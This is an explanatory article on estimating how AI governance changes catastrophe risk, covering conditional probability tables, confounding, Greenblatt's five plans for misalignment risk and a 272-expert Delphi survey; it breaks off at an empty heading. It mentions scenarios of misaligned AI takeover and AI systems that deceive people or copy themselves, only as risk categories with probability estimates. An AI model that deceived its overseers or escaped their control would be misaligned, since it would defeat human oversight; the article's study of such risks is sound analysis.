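# Estimating how much the quality of governance changes the probability of an AI catastrophe

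## What a table of governance and catastrophe contains

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, public agencies, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone release an engineered disease or by permanently escaping human control, and many of them hope that better governance would make this less likely. It is harder to say how much less likely, but the answer affects how much money and political effort governance deserves. A few researchers and expert panels have estimated the probability of a catastrophe under weak governance and under strong governance, and they use the difference to argue for or against spending on governance.

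A single figure for the probability of catastrophe omits this information. Anyone who puts the risk at 20% has assumed something about what governments and companies will do, usually without stating it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard and had to choose a common interpretation of them. They chose "business as usual", meaning that people keep working against the danger about as hard as they did when the estimate was published. They suspected that this interpretation overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and rules, but they acknowledged that economic growth might increase the risk by making the world more fragile.

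### Probability under a condition

A conditional probability is the probability of one event if something else is true. Suppose that a stretch of road is icy on one winter day in ten, and that a driver has an 11% chance of skidding there on an icy day and a 1% chance on any other day. Mathematicians write the icy figure as P(skid | ice) = 11% and read the upright bar as "given". This figure doesn't show how often the road is icy, which is also needed to calculate the chance of skidding on a random winter day: (10% × 11%) + (90% × 1%) = 2%.

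The structure stays the same when governance replaces the weather and catastrophe replaces the skid. A **governance level** is a described state of rules, institutions and political will. A **conditional probability table** has one row for each level, giving the probability of catastrophe if that level holds. Each level also has a **weight**, which is the probability that it comes about. The figures in the following table are invented and were chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

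| Governance level (invented example) | Weight | Risk of catastrophe at this level | Weight times risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 30% | 15.00 points |
| Moderate | 35% | 15% | 5.25 points |
| Strong | 15% | 5% | 0.75 points |
| All levels | 100% | | 21.00 points |

The **overall risk** is the probability of catastrophe across all governance levels: each row's risk times its weight, added up. Here it comes to

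0.50 × 30% + 0.35 × 15% + 0.15 × 5% = 21%.

Together, the figures in the table imply a 21% overall probability of catastrophe, although no row contains that number. Weak governance accounts for 15 of those 21 percentage points. So if a catastrophe happened in this invented world, the chance that it happened under weak governance would be 15/21, or about 71%.

The **risk gap** is the difference, in percentage points, between the risks at two governance levels. The gap between weak and strong governance is 25 points, but this is the effect of going from certainly weak to certainly strong governance, and neither is certain now. With the weights in the table, even a guarantee of strong governance would lower the overall risk by only 16 points, from 21% to 5%. A real campaign, law or research programme would do less, such as making strong governance somewhat more likely. Suppose it moves 10 points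 of weight from weak to strong, so that the weights become 40, 35 and 25%. The overall risk is then 12 + 5.25 + 1.25 = 18.5%, a fall of 2.5 points. Multiplying the weight moved by the risk gap gives the same result, since 10% of 25 points is 2.5 points. If the same 10 points of weight moved from weak to moderate governance instead, the gap would be 15 points and the overall risk would fall by 1.5 points.

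The risk of catastrophe observed alongside strong governance may differ from the risk that would result from strengthening governance. Slow progress in AI, for example, could both give governments time to write good rules and lower the danger directly. The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, an appendix on oil-spill risk in Alaska, gives the same caution about a diagram of tanker accidents, where the arrows show the order in which an analyst conditions one probability on another "and not causality".

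The fall of 2.5 points is an absolute reduction. As a share of the initial 21% risk, it is a relative reduction of about 12%. If a more optimistic author halved every risk in the table, to 15, 7.5 and 2.5%, and kept the same weights, the overall risk would be 10.5% and the same shift of weight would lower it by 1.25 points. The absolute reduction would be half as large, but the relative reduction would still be about 12%.

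Confusion between relative and absolute reductions in risk has long been familiar in medicine. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of breast screening, where a 25% reduction in the risk of dying from breast cancer sounds large, but the same data amount to one fewer death among 1,000 women. According to *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool to Teach Relative and Absolute Risk Reductions*, both laypeople and health professionals find the relative form more convincing. The claim that strong governance "cuts the risk by 83%" would be true of the invented table, where the risk falls from 30% to 5%, and also of a table where it falls from 0.6% to 0.1%. Anyone setting a budget needs the reduction in percentage points, which is 25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

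### What the author of a table has to decide

The arithmetic is short, and most of the work is in the decisions made before it. Each of those decisions can change the answer even if the author's view of the world stays the same.

The number of levels in the table affects how much governance appears to matter. An author who finds "moderate" too vague might merge it with "strong" and keep only two rows, weak governance and everything better. The merged row has a weight of 50% and a risk of 12%, which is the average of 15% and 5%, weighted 35 to 15. The overall risk is still 21%, but the gap between the top and bottom rows has shrunk from 25 points to 18. Shifting 10 points of weight from weak governance to the best row now appears to reduce the overall risk by 1.8 points instead of 2.5. Two authors with identical beliefs could publish these two tables, and a reader who compared only the gaps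 would conclude that they disagreed.

The boundaries between levels also matter, because each row averages over many different futures. "Strong" could include a treaty with inspectors, a licensing law in a single country, or a voluntary agreement that companies keep. If an author reserves the word for the treaty, the row's weight falls and its risk probably falls too, so the gap widens although nothing in the world has changed. An author can also write the answer into the definition. If "strong governance" means governance that succeeds in keeping AI under control, its risk of a loss of control is close to zero whatever the facts are, and the gap reflects the author's wording. A usable level is defined by things that someone could check before the outcome is known, such as which laws are in force and who enforces them.

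Even a well-described level of governance needs an account of how the harm would come about under it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a probability without such a scenario means little, since the scenario defines how one event depends on another. In a governance table, the author would have to say which step towards catastrophe a licensing law, for example, is supposed to block. An author can fill in a row without saying this, but a critic then has very little to dispute.

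The table also needs a definition of catastrophe. Published definitions range from a loss of 100 billion dollars to the permanent loss of human control over AI, so a 15% risk could refer to either. Beard and colleagues found the same problem throughout their review. Some of their sources estimated the chance of human extinction, others the chance of a global catastrophe or the collapse of civilisation, and some did not specify how severe the event would be. Rules that prevent an expensive accident may be useless against a loss of control, so the difference governance makes to the probability of one kind of catastrophe cannot be used for another.

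The definition needs a time horizon, because a steady chance of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over ten years and about 26% over thirty. Governance may also change within that horizon, for example from weak in 2030 to strong in 2040, so an author has to say whether the "strong" row means strong at the end, strong on average or strong when dangerous systems first appear.

Finally, the levels have to cover all cases without overlapping, or their weights cannot meaningfully add up to 100%. The National Academies recommend the same rule for categories of ship accident, where it suits the system. A single scale of weak, moderate and strong may miss a case, because governance could also be strong and harmful, as when a government uses its control over AI to seize power. If that case has a weight of 10% and a risk of 40%, and the other three weights are scaled down to make room for it, the overall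 risk rises from 21% to 22.9%, and stronger governance is no longer safer in every row.

### Where the numbers come from

People commonly understand a probability either as a frequency in a long series of trials, such as the share of days on which a road freezes, or, on the Bayesian view, as a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in and can be asked to justify. Nobody can count AI catastrophes under weak and strong governance, so the entries in a governance table can only be degrees of belief. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources in their review, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

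Engineers faced a milder form of this difficulty decades ago, and the governance tables borrow from the method they developed, probabilistic risk assessment. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment*, reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. The analyst maps the sequences of events that lead to an accident, gives each step a probability that depends on the steps before it, and combines them. Apostolakis answers the complaint that such probabilities are unrealistic by pointing out that analysts can't divide failures by trials when a system has hardly ever failed. He says they have to use whatever evidence there is, chiefly past experience and expert judgement.

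The practice became prominent through a study of nuclear reactors that the US government published in 1975, known as the Reactor Safety Study or WASH-1400. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* recounts its history, which is useful to anyone estimating the probability of an unprecedented event. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission spent three years and 3 million dollars on the study. They used fault trees, diagrams from the aerospace industry that start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that could combine to produce it. They estimated very low accident probabilities and presented them with more confidence than their limited data allowed. An outside committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the Commission disowned the study's executive summary. The accident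 at Three Mile Island happened two months later and involved a small loss of coolant and errors by operators. The study had named both as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, which supported its account of how a reactor could fail, even though its calculations had been criticized.

A table of governance levels most resembles a later branch of this work. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, objected that the classical method concentrated on the physical system and left out the organisation around it, although management was a frequent root cause of major failures. The National Academies appendix shows how their approach would work for a tanker that loses power and drifts towards the shore. The analyst grades the skill of captains and crews, estimates how common each grade is among the ships that visit the area, and assesses the probability of running aground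 at each grade. The grades correspond to the table's levels, their frequencies to its weights, and the probabilities of running aground to its risks. Management affects the weights, because a company that hires and trains better people moves weight from the poor grades to the good ones.

Such an analysis can also guide spending. *Management Errors and System Reliability* (Paté-Cornell and Bea, 1992) traced the failure of one type of offshore platform to errors in design, construction and operation. Loads much higher than the designers had planned for accounted for only about 5% of the failure probability. Improving design review was a more cost-effective way to add safety than strengthening the structure. Advocates of AI governance hope to make the same kind of argument.

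In one respect, the comparison makes the AI tables look better grounded than they are. An analyst can count the ships in a harbour, so the weight given to "poorly trained crew" is a share of a real population. A 50% weight for weak governance is not a share of anything, because there will be only one history of AI governance. Engineers can also check their estimates against results. Apostolakis cites an early assessment of the Space Shuttle whose analysts were 90% confident that the chance of losing the vehicle lay between 1 in 230 and 1 in 76 flights. By 2003 there had been two losses in 113 flights, about 1 in 57, which is slightly worse than the pessimistic end of the range but of the right order of magnitude. Apostolakis thought his field could not handle the factor closest to governance, which is safety culture, or how seriously an organisation takes safety in practice. Safety culture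 is easy to blame after an accident, but nobody had found indicators that would reveal a bad one in advance. He expected quantitative assessments to leave it out "for a very long time, if ever".

AI risk is also hard to estimate for technical reasons. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, whereas a modern AI system can't be divided into such components and may fail in ways that no diagram shows. For novel or rare events, the paper therefore recommends coarse bands, such as one per order of magnitude, over precise figures. In the invented table, bands of 1 to 10% and 10 to 100% would still separate strong governance from the rest, but weak governance at 30% and moderate governance at 15% would fall in the same band.

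## One researcher's table: five plans from strong to absent political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described five scenarios that differ in how much political will there is to deal with misaligned AI. Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. He estimated the risk of an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems end up in control instead of people, at 7% where political will is strongest and 75% where there is almost none. Based on these estimates, he advised working mainly on Plans C and D, towards the weak end of the scale.

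### The five plans

The plans differ in how much lead time they leave. Lead time is roughly how long developers can spend making AI safe before a less careful rival overtakes them.

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead and spends it on safety | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
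| D | A small team inside a company, with little support from the institution | Less than under Plan C |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Almost none |

The plans also differ in what people can do with the time. Under Plan A they invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly and under control. Under Plan C the leading company has only months, so it aims for a fast handoff, in which people entrust further safety work to AI systems, and accepts that the result may be "janky". With limited computing power, the small team in Plan D tries to get useful safety research out of the company's AI systems and to prepare a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. Under Plan E people have nothing comparable to work with, so Greenblatt recommends building political will instead.

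The lead times in these rows are easier to check than labels such as "weak" and "strong", but they leave gaps. A lead of five years, for example, falls between Plans A and B.

### From the rows to an overall risk

Greenblatt returned to the plans in 2026, when he and five others wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends an international slowdown but does not predict one. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultancy's explainer written with AI help, reports some of Greenblatt's newer estimates. He put the risk of takeover at about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D, and the chance of Plan D happening at 28%.

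That leaves 72% of the weight for everything else. The five authors who gave weights put 3 to 15% on Plan A and 8 to 15% on Plan B. The project split Plan C into a version with domestic regulation, at 8 to 25%, and a version without it, at 10 to 20%. The next table, which is not Greenblatt's own, combines these ranges with his risk estimates from both years. It uses the same risk for both versions of Plan C and an assumed 13.5% risk for Plan B, halfway between A and C. The two cases show how far the weights can differ within the authors' ranges, with any remainder going to Plan E.

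| Plan | Risk of takeover | Weight, case 1 | Weight times risk | Weight, case 2 | Weight times risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | 15% | 1.05 points | 3% | 0.21 points |
| B | 13.5% (assumed) | 15% | 2.03 points | 8% | 1.08 points |
| C | 20% | 42% | 8.40 points | 18% | 3.60 points |
| D | 45% | 28% | 12.60 points | 28% | 12.60 points |
| E | 75% | 0% | 0 points | 43% | 32.25 points |
| All plans | | 100% | 24.1 points | 100% | 49.7 points |

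The overall risk is about 24% in case 1 and about 50% in case 2, with each row's risk the same in both cases. Most of the difference comes from the probability given to Plan E. Case 2 is extreme because the remaining probability would also have to cover a worldwide halt to AI development and anything else missing from the list.

### Whether the advice follows

One way to advance Plans C and D is to make them go better if they happen, for example by developing safety techniques that Plan D's small team has the resources to use. This lowers a plan's risk without changing its weight, so overall risk falls by the weight times the reduction in the plan's risk. Cutting Plan D's risk by a tenth, from 45% to 40.5%, lowers overall risk by 0.28 × 4.5 = 1.26 percentage points. Eliminating Plan A's risk would lower overall risk by less, 1.05 points in case 1 and 0.21 in case 2.

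Greenblatt made this argument informally in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said the safety community had focused too much on optimistic worlds, and he thought it reasonable to concentrate on desperate ones "because that's where a lot of the risk lives". In case 1, Plans C and D account for 87% of the overall risk, which fits his advice. In case 2, they account for about a third and Plan E for 65%, so the same reasoning would favour getting the world out of Plan E.

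Effort can also move the world from one plan to another. The saving is then the weight moved times the risk gap, and the composite table gives these values for a single percentage point of weight:

| Move | Risk gap | Fall in overall risk per point of weight |
|---|---|---|
| E to D | 30 points | 0.30 points |
| D to C | 25 points | 0.25 points |
| D to A | 38 points | 0.38 points |
| C to A | 13 points | 0.13 points |

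Moving a point from D to A is worth about one and a half times as much as moving it from D to C. So a campaigner with a fixed budget should aim for Plan C only if the money would move at least one and a half times as much weight there as to Plan A. If the budget could move either 2 points to Plan C or 1 point to Plan A, risk would fall by 0.50 or 0.38 points respectively, and Plan C would be the better target. If it could move only 1.2 points to Plan C, risk would fall by 0.30 points, and Plan A would be better. Greenblatt stresses the role of AI companies' leaders and staff, and it's plausible that persuading one company to use a few months' lead is far easier than getting the United States and China to agree on a ten-year slowdown. But that is a separate political judgement, which can't be derived from the risks and weights.

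There is a similar trade-off between making a better plan more likely and reducing the risk within a worse one. Cutting Plan D's risk by a tenth lowers the total risk by 1.26 percentage points, as much as moving 3.3 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. Plan A has only a 3% chance in the table, so that shift would more than double its probability. A safety engineer can probably do more to reduce the risk within Plan D, while a diplomat may have a better chance of making Plan A more likely, so the better option depends partly on a person's role.

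Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, uses nearly the same plans but sets the opposite priority. Marsh agrees that Plans C and D are the most likely and A the least likely, and thinks A is by far the safest, but mainly wants early US policy to shift the world towards Plans A and B. The proposals include a congressional committee on advanced AI, a registry of AI chips, and equipment that would let data centres run approved models but stop them from training new ones. Marsh expects that a small investment in ways of verifying an agreement would make a deal easier to reach. If so, a small effort would raise the probability of Plan A, and the larger gap in risk would make that the better priority. Greenblatt and Marsh could agree on every row of the table and still give different advice, because they may disagree about what a given effort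 would achieve.

Marsh also points out that a push for government action can backfire. Helping the United States to race, for instance by making it easier to sabotage foreign data centres, might bring China to the negotiating table or might make a deal less attractive to Washington. According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* warns that Plan B could easily turn into sabotage without any slowdown, which it considers worse than Plan D. If a campaign moves 4 points of weight out of Plan D, with 1 going to Plan A and 3 to Plan B, the composite figures imply that the overall risk falls by 0.38 + 0.95 = 1.33 points. If those 3 points went instead to a botched Plan B with an invented risk of 60%, the overall risk would rise by 0.07 points, even though political will had increased.

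The 7% for Plan A may also be out of date. Hamamoto reports that the individual *AI 2040* authors put the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A at 70 to 81%, or a risk of 19 to 30%. If Greenblatt's own newer estimate lies in that range, his gap between D and A shrinks from 38 points to between 15 and 26. The gap between D and C is 25 points, so moving a point of weight from D to C would reduce risk about as much as moving it from D to A, or more. His advice would then no longer depend on Plan C being easier to bring about.

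Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, gave figures that support the other side. He put the risk at 90% under Plan D, roughly 70% under Plan C, and 19 to 30% under Plan A. On these figures, moving a percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the risk at least three times as much as moving it from Plan D to Plan C. The comparison is approximate, because the estimates for Plan C come from the scenario's main text and the others from a supplement with its own assumptions. The two men differ by a factor of two on the danger of Plan D but by only 5 points on the gap between D and C. They seem to disagree most about how much safer a long international slowdown would be than a short pause by one company.

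### What the rows assume

Political will, lead time and competence all rise together from Plan E to Plan A. The *AI 2040* comparison, as Hamamoto summarises it, gives Plan A a million researcher-years of safety work, against 200 for Plan D, and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety. The two plans differ in time, people, hardware and politics all at once, so nobody can tell from the comparison what any one of these would do alone. Some combinations also have no obvious row. A US government that cares a great deal about safety but has a lead of only one month has Plan B's political will and less time than Plan C. A company with a two-year lead and no interest in using it doesn't clearly fit a row either.

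Each row also assumes average execution. This matters a lot for Plan A, because the agreement has to last for years. Hamamoto reports that Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to *AI 2040*, thinks the biggest danger is that the deal goes too slowly and collapses. His precedents are nuclear arms treaties that lasted for decades before lapsing in 2026 and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. If a collapse returned the world to Plan D's 45% risk, and an agreement that held were perfectly safe, Plan A's 7% risk would allow at most a 7/45, or 16%, chance of collapse. A risk of 19% would allow up to 42%. Someone who expects such treaties to fail about half the time can accept either figure only if they also believe that a failed agreement would leave the world much safer than Plan D would.

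Greenblatt made all these judgements himself. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi notes that he was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in a ranking of AI forecasters for 2025, which is some reason to trust his sense of where the technology is going. But those forecasts could soon be checked against events, and his risk estimates for all five plans can't be. His table also doesn't show how widely people who know the subject equally well disagree. For Plan C, the six *AI 2040* authors, who had worked on the same scenario for about a year, gave estimates ranging from Greenblatt's 20% to roughly 70% from Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen.

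The comparison also depends on which outcomes count as a catastrophe. Greenblatt counts misaligned takeover, while Marsh also counts takeovers by people, such as a dictator who rules with the help of AI. Eli Lifland, who wrote the *AI 2040* comparison, estimated both the chance of avoiding misaligned takeover and the chance of a great future. He estimates that moving from Plan D to Plan A lowers the risk of takeover by 47 percentage points, from 75% to 28%, but the risk of missing a great future by only 32, from 90% to 58%. He rates Plan B slightly better than the regulated version of Plan C at avoiding takeover and no better at producing a great future. A reader who worries about concentrated power as well as misaligned AI might therefore rank the middle plans differently.

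### Common causes

Even a perfectly accurate table could mislead someone who wants to know how governance affects the risk, because governance and catastrophe may share a **common cause**. Such a factor affects both, and it can shrink the risk gap, inflate it or reverse its sign. The difficulty of the technical problem could be one. If AI systems keep misbehaving in alarming ways, governments have more reason to act, but takeover is also more likely whatever they do.

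The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the risk of catastrophe is 50% under weak governance and 30% under strong governance. If it is easy, the risks are 10% and 6%. Strong governance removes two fifths of the risk in both cases. Suppose also that frightened governments act more often when the problem is hard, so strong governance arises in 80% of hard cases and 20% of easy ones.

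Half of all worlds then have strong governance, and 80% of those are hard worlds. The risk among them is

0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 6% = 25.2%.

Of the worlds with weak governance, only 20% are hard. The risk among them is

0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 10% = 18%.

An author who knew all this would correctly fill in a conditional probability table with 25.2% for strong governance and 18% for weak. Strong governance lowers the risk in every world, but a reader of the table might conclude that it is dangerous.

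We can find the effect of governance by supposing it is imposed regardless of how hard the problem is, so that hard and easy worlds remain equally likely. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.50 × 30% + 0.50 × 6% = 18% under strong governance and 0.50 × 50% + 0.50 × 10% = 30% under weak governance.

| Governance | Risk if hard | Risk if easy | Risk where this level arises by itself | Risk if someone imposes it |
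|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 10% | 18% | 30% |
| Strong | 30% | 6% | 25.2% | 18% |

Imposing strong instead of weak governance cuts the risk by 12 points, but in the ordinary table the risk is 7.2 points higher under strong governance. (18% appears twice by coincidence.) In causal notation, the ordinary table contains P(catastrophe | strong), and a policymaker needs P(catastrophe | do(strong)), where "do" means that someone sets the level from outside. Both are averages of the same two risks, 30% in hard worlds and 6% in easy ones. The ordinary figure weights them by how common hard and easy worlds are among those that end up with strong governance, and the "do" figure weights them by how common those worlds are overall.

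The opposite bias can arise when some societies are more competent than others. A society with capable officials and careful engineers tends to write good rules, but it would build safer AI even without them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a competent society faces a risk of 10% under weak governance and 8% under strong, while an incompetent one faces 40% and 32%. Suppose also that the two kinds of society are equally likely, and that strong governance arises in 80% of competent societies and 20% of incompetent ones. The ordinary table then shows a risk of 34% under weak governance and 12.8% under strong, a gap of 21.2 points. Imposing each level of governance on every society would give 25% and 20%, a gap of 5 points, so the table overstates the effect of governance more than fourfold.

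Either bias could affect Greenblatt's plans. Governments might agree to Plan A only after a terrible accident with AI, in which case Plan A worlds would tend to be unusually dangerous, and the plan would be reducing risk by more than the 7% figure suggests. Or governments might agree because they are unusually sensible, in which case some of the safety would have come without the plan. The second possibility seems particularly likely for the gap between Plans D and C. A company that chooses to spend its lead on safety probably has careful managers, who would have done many other things right. If careful management accounted for 10 of the 25 points, a law that forced the same pause on a careless company would reduce risk by only 15 points.

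### Asking about an imposed policy, or adding the cause

One remedy is to ask experts to suppose that a particular licensing law takes effect in 2028, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI looks by then or how capable the government is, and to estimate the risk with and without the law. Lifland's estimates partly do this, since they assume that someone attempts each plan from early 2029. The fixed starting date makes the plans easier to compare, but an expert who hears that the United States and China are attempting Plan A may still infer that something has frightened both governments.

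The imposed policy also has to be realistic. Strong governance that arises on its own usually has public support and officials who believe in it. Without that support, the same rules might go unenforced, so their effect could be smaller than the 12 points in the invented example. The question needs to specify who enforces the rules and with what resources, or the expert will have to guess.

The other remedy is to add the common cause to the table, with separate risks for hard and easy problems as above. This takes more work because Greenblatt's five plans would need ten risks instead of five, plus the chance of each plan in hard and in easy worlds. Separating competent from incompetent societies as well would bring the number of risks to twenty. This remedy also corrects only for causes that the author has thought of.

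But the larger table shows where a campaign would do the most good. In the example with hard and easy problems, strong governance lowers the risk by 20 points in a hard world and 4 in an easy one. Moving 10 points of weight from weak to strong governance would lower the overall risk by 2 points if all 10 came from hard worlds, and by 0.4 if they all came from easy ones. Most of the worlds that still have weak governance are easy, because governments in most of the hard ones have already acted. If the 10 points were drawn at random from the weakly governed worlds, the overall risk would fall by 0.72 points.

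An author who adds causes in this way should leave out anything that governance itself produces. Lead time is the obvious example in Greenblatt's plans, since buying time is one of the main ways political will is supposed to reduce the risk. Comparing Plans A and D only in worlds with the same lead time would remove that benefit, and could lead the author to conclude that an international agreement achieves very little.

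## A panel of 272 experts: risk with and without mitigation

Greenblatt's table contains one person's judgements. In the autumn of 2025, researchers based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts a comparable pair of questions: how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody does more to prevent it, and how likely if governments and companies make a sensible effort. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody does more. With a sensible effort, five remained above 10%.

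### The panel and its questions

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer privately, see everyone's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team invited people from its own database and colleagues whom participants suggested, and 163 of these 826 people took part. It also approached professional networks and let people nominate themselves, but could not track responses for those two routes. About 79% of the panel came from North America or Europe, and nine panelists worked at a frontier AI company.

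The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts most of 1,725 documented risks into categories, from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts estimated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who work on a danger probably know the most about it, but they may also have chosen the work because the danger worried them.

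In the main question, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked how likely "each of the following levels of harm" was to occur from the named risk between 2025 and 2030, "Assuming Business as Usual". In that scenario, organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In the pragmatic mitigations scenario, they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

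Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Severe harm includes up to a million deaths or a loss of up to 10 billion dollars. Catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths, a loss of at least 100 billion dollars, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and experts were instructed to use the highest level that applied.

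The team then averaged the points that experts had given to each level. It also turned each distribution into a severity score from 1 to 5, which MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* describes as the average of the level numbers, weighted by their probabilities. For example, probabilities of 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5% for levels 1 to 5 give a score of 2.55. This method counts the step from negligible to minor harm as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic, so the probability of the top level is a better guide to catastrophe than the score.

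### The size of the gaps

The next table gives the mean probability of catastrophe for six of the risks. The business-as-usual figure for environmental harm comes from PPC Land, a trade news site, and the other figures come from the study.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Risk gap | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 10 points | 44% |
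| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 points | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 points | 39% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 8 points | 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 points | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 10 points | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing to deploy AI before it is safe. The fifth risk that stayed above 10% with mitigations was inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

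The smallest gaps were for risks that started low. Six of the 24 risks were below 10% under business as usual, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more with mitigations, so the gap for those six must be under 5 points. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the gravest risks may have larger gaps because experts think they are easier to reduce or are already being worked on, or simply because higher estimates have more room to fall. Room to fall can't fully explain the pattern, because competitive dynamics and environmental harm both start at about 17% but fall by very different amounts. However, different people rated the two risks, and only 34 rated environmental harm, so some of that contrast could come from who answered.

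The average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities has a 95% interval of 16.9 to 26.4%. The interval describes how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, and it would narrow with a bigger panel even if the experts disagreed just as much. With about 120 raters, that width implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 points among individual answers. Since nobody can answer below zero, many people probably gave figures well under 21.5% while a minority gave very high ones.

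The study estimates each risk under two scenarios but gives no overall risk. If each of the 18 risks independently had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the risks mostly covered the same few events, the total might be little higher than the largest single figure. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding the figures up. They also didn't ask how likely either scenario was, so the study provides no weights for combining the two.

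### What the gap measures

In the second scenario companies and governments both act, so the 10 points for dangerous capabilities can't be attributed to governance alone. The experts' written comments mention very different measures. On privacy, one listed engineering steps such as keeping less data and turning off the logging of users' prompts by default. On discrimination, another listed bias audits, more varied training data and basic compliance with regulation. A third included pressure from advertisers among the measures against toxic content.

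Suppose an expert puts the risk at 20% with no new measures, 15% if only companies act, 16% if only governments act and 12% if both do. The panel was given only two of these four scenarios, so the study would record only the 8-point drop from 20% to 12%. New public rules would lower the risk by 4 points if companies were doing nothing, or by 3 if they were already acting. The rules might also be the reason companies act, in which case more of the 8-point drop would be due to them.

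Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigations short, because a more specific one, such as a share of national income, might have anchored experts on a number that meant little to them. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies, which adds noise to the comparison. More seriously, experts could also have confused how likely good governance is with how much it would reduce the risk. One expert on false information saw "no realistic chance" that states would create the right incentives, because some governments benefit from the problem. That is an opinion about how likely a governance level is, but the question asked for the risk if that level holds. Anyone who mixed the two would report a small gap between the risk with and without mitigation, even if they thought the measures would work.

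The word "cost-effective" could bias the gap in either direction. It excludes very expensive steps, such as the ten-year slowdown in Greenblatt's Plan A, so the gap may understate what strong governance could achieve. It also implies that the efforts achieve something for their cost, which is part of what the experts were supposed to judge. This second problem is clearest for one of the 24 risks, "governance failure", which the panel put at about 14% under business as usual. An expert who assumes that governments make cost-effective efforts has already assumed a lower risk of governance failure.

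Every expert answered for both scenarios, so comparing the two answers cancels out some of each expert's general pessimism. However, someone who has just given a number for business as usual is unlikely to give a higher one after seeing the word "mitigations". The severity scores fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for all 24 risks. Such similar falls for such different risks might mean that experts subtracted about the same amount from their first answer out of habit. Showing each scenario to a different half of the panel would test this, although it would leave only 17 raters per scenario for environmental harm.

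The definition of catastrophe affects the gap most. The threshold is a loss of 100 billion dollars, roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly output. It was 10 billion in pilot tests, but the team raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. One expert spread the new threshold over five years and argued that worldwide scam losses already exceed the resulting 20 billion dollars a year. On that reading, many ordinary frauds could together count as a catastrophe.

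Human extinction is far less likely. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, and where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35%. The tournaments had different participants, so the difference in definition doesn't explain the whole gap. But if the risk at that threshold were 0.35%, even perfect governance could lower it by only 0.35 percentage points, so the panel's 10-point reduction can't be used in an argument about extinction.

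The same problem affects a claim on the study's website. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The paper cites American dam safety guidelines for this, but a dam failure is a much narrower event than anything that reaches the top of a ten-part scale. The paper also concludes that lowering the risk requires instruments such as regulation, liability and compulsory insurance. This may well be right, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which measures would work. Their case for those instruments rests mainly on an argument about competition between companies.

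### Asking experts for probabilities

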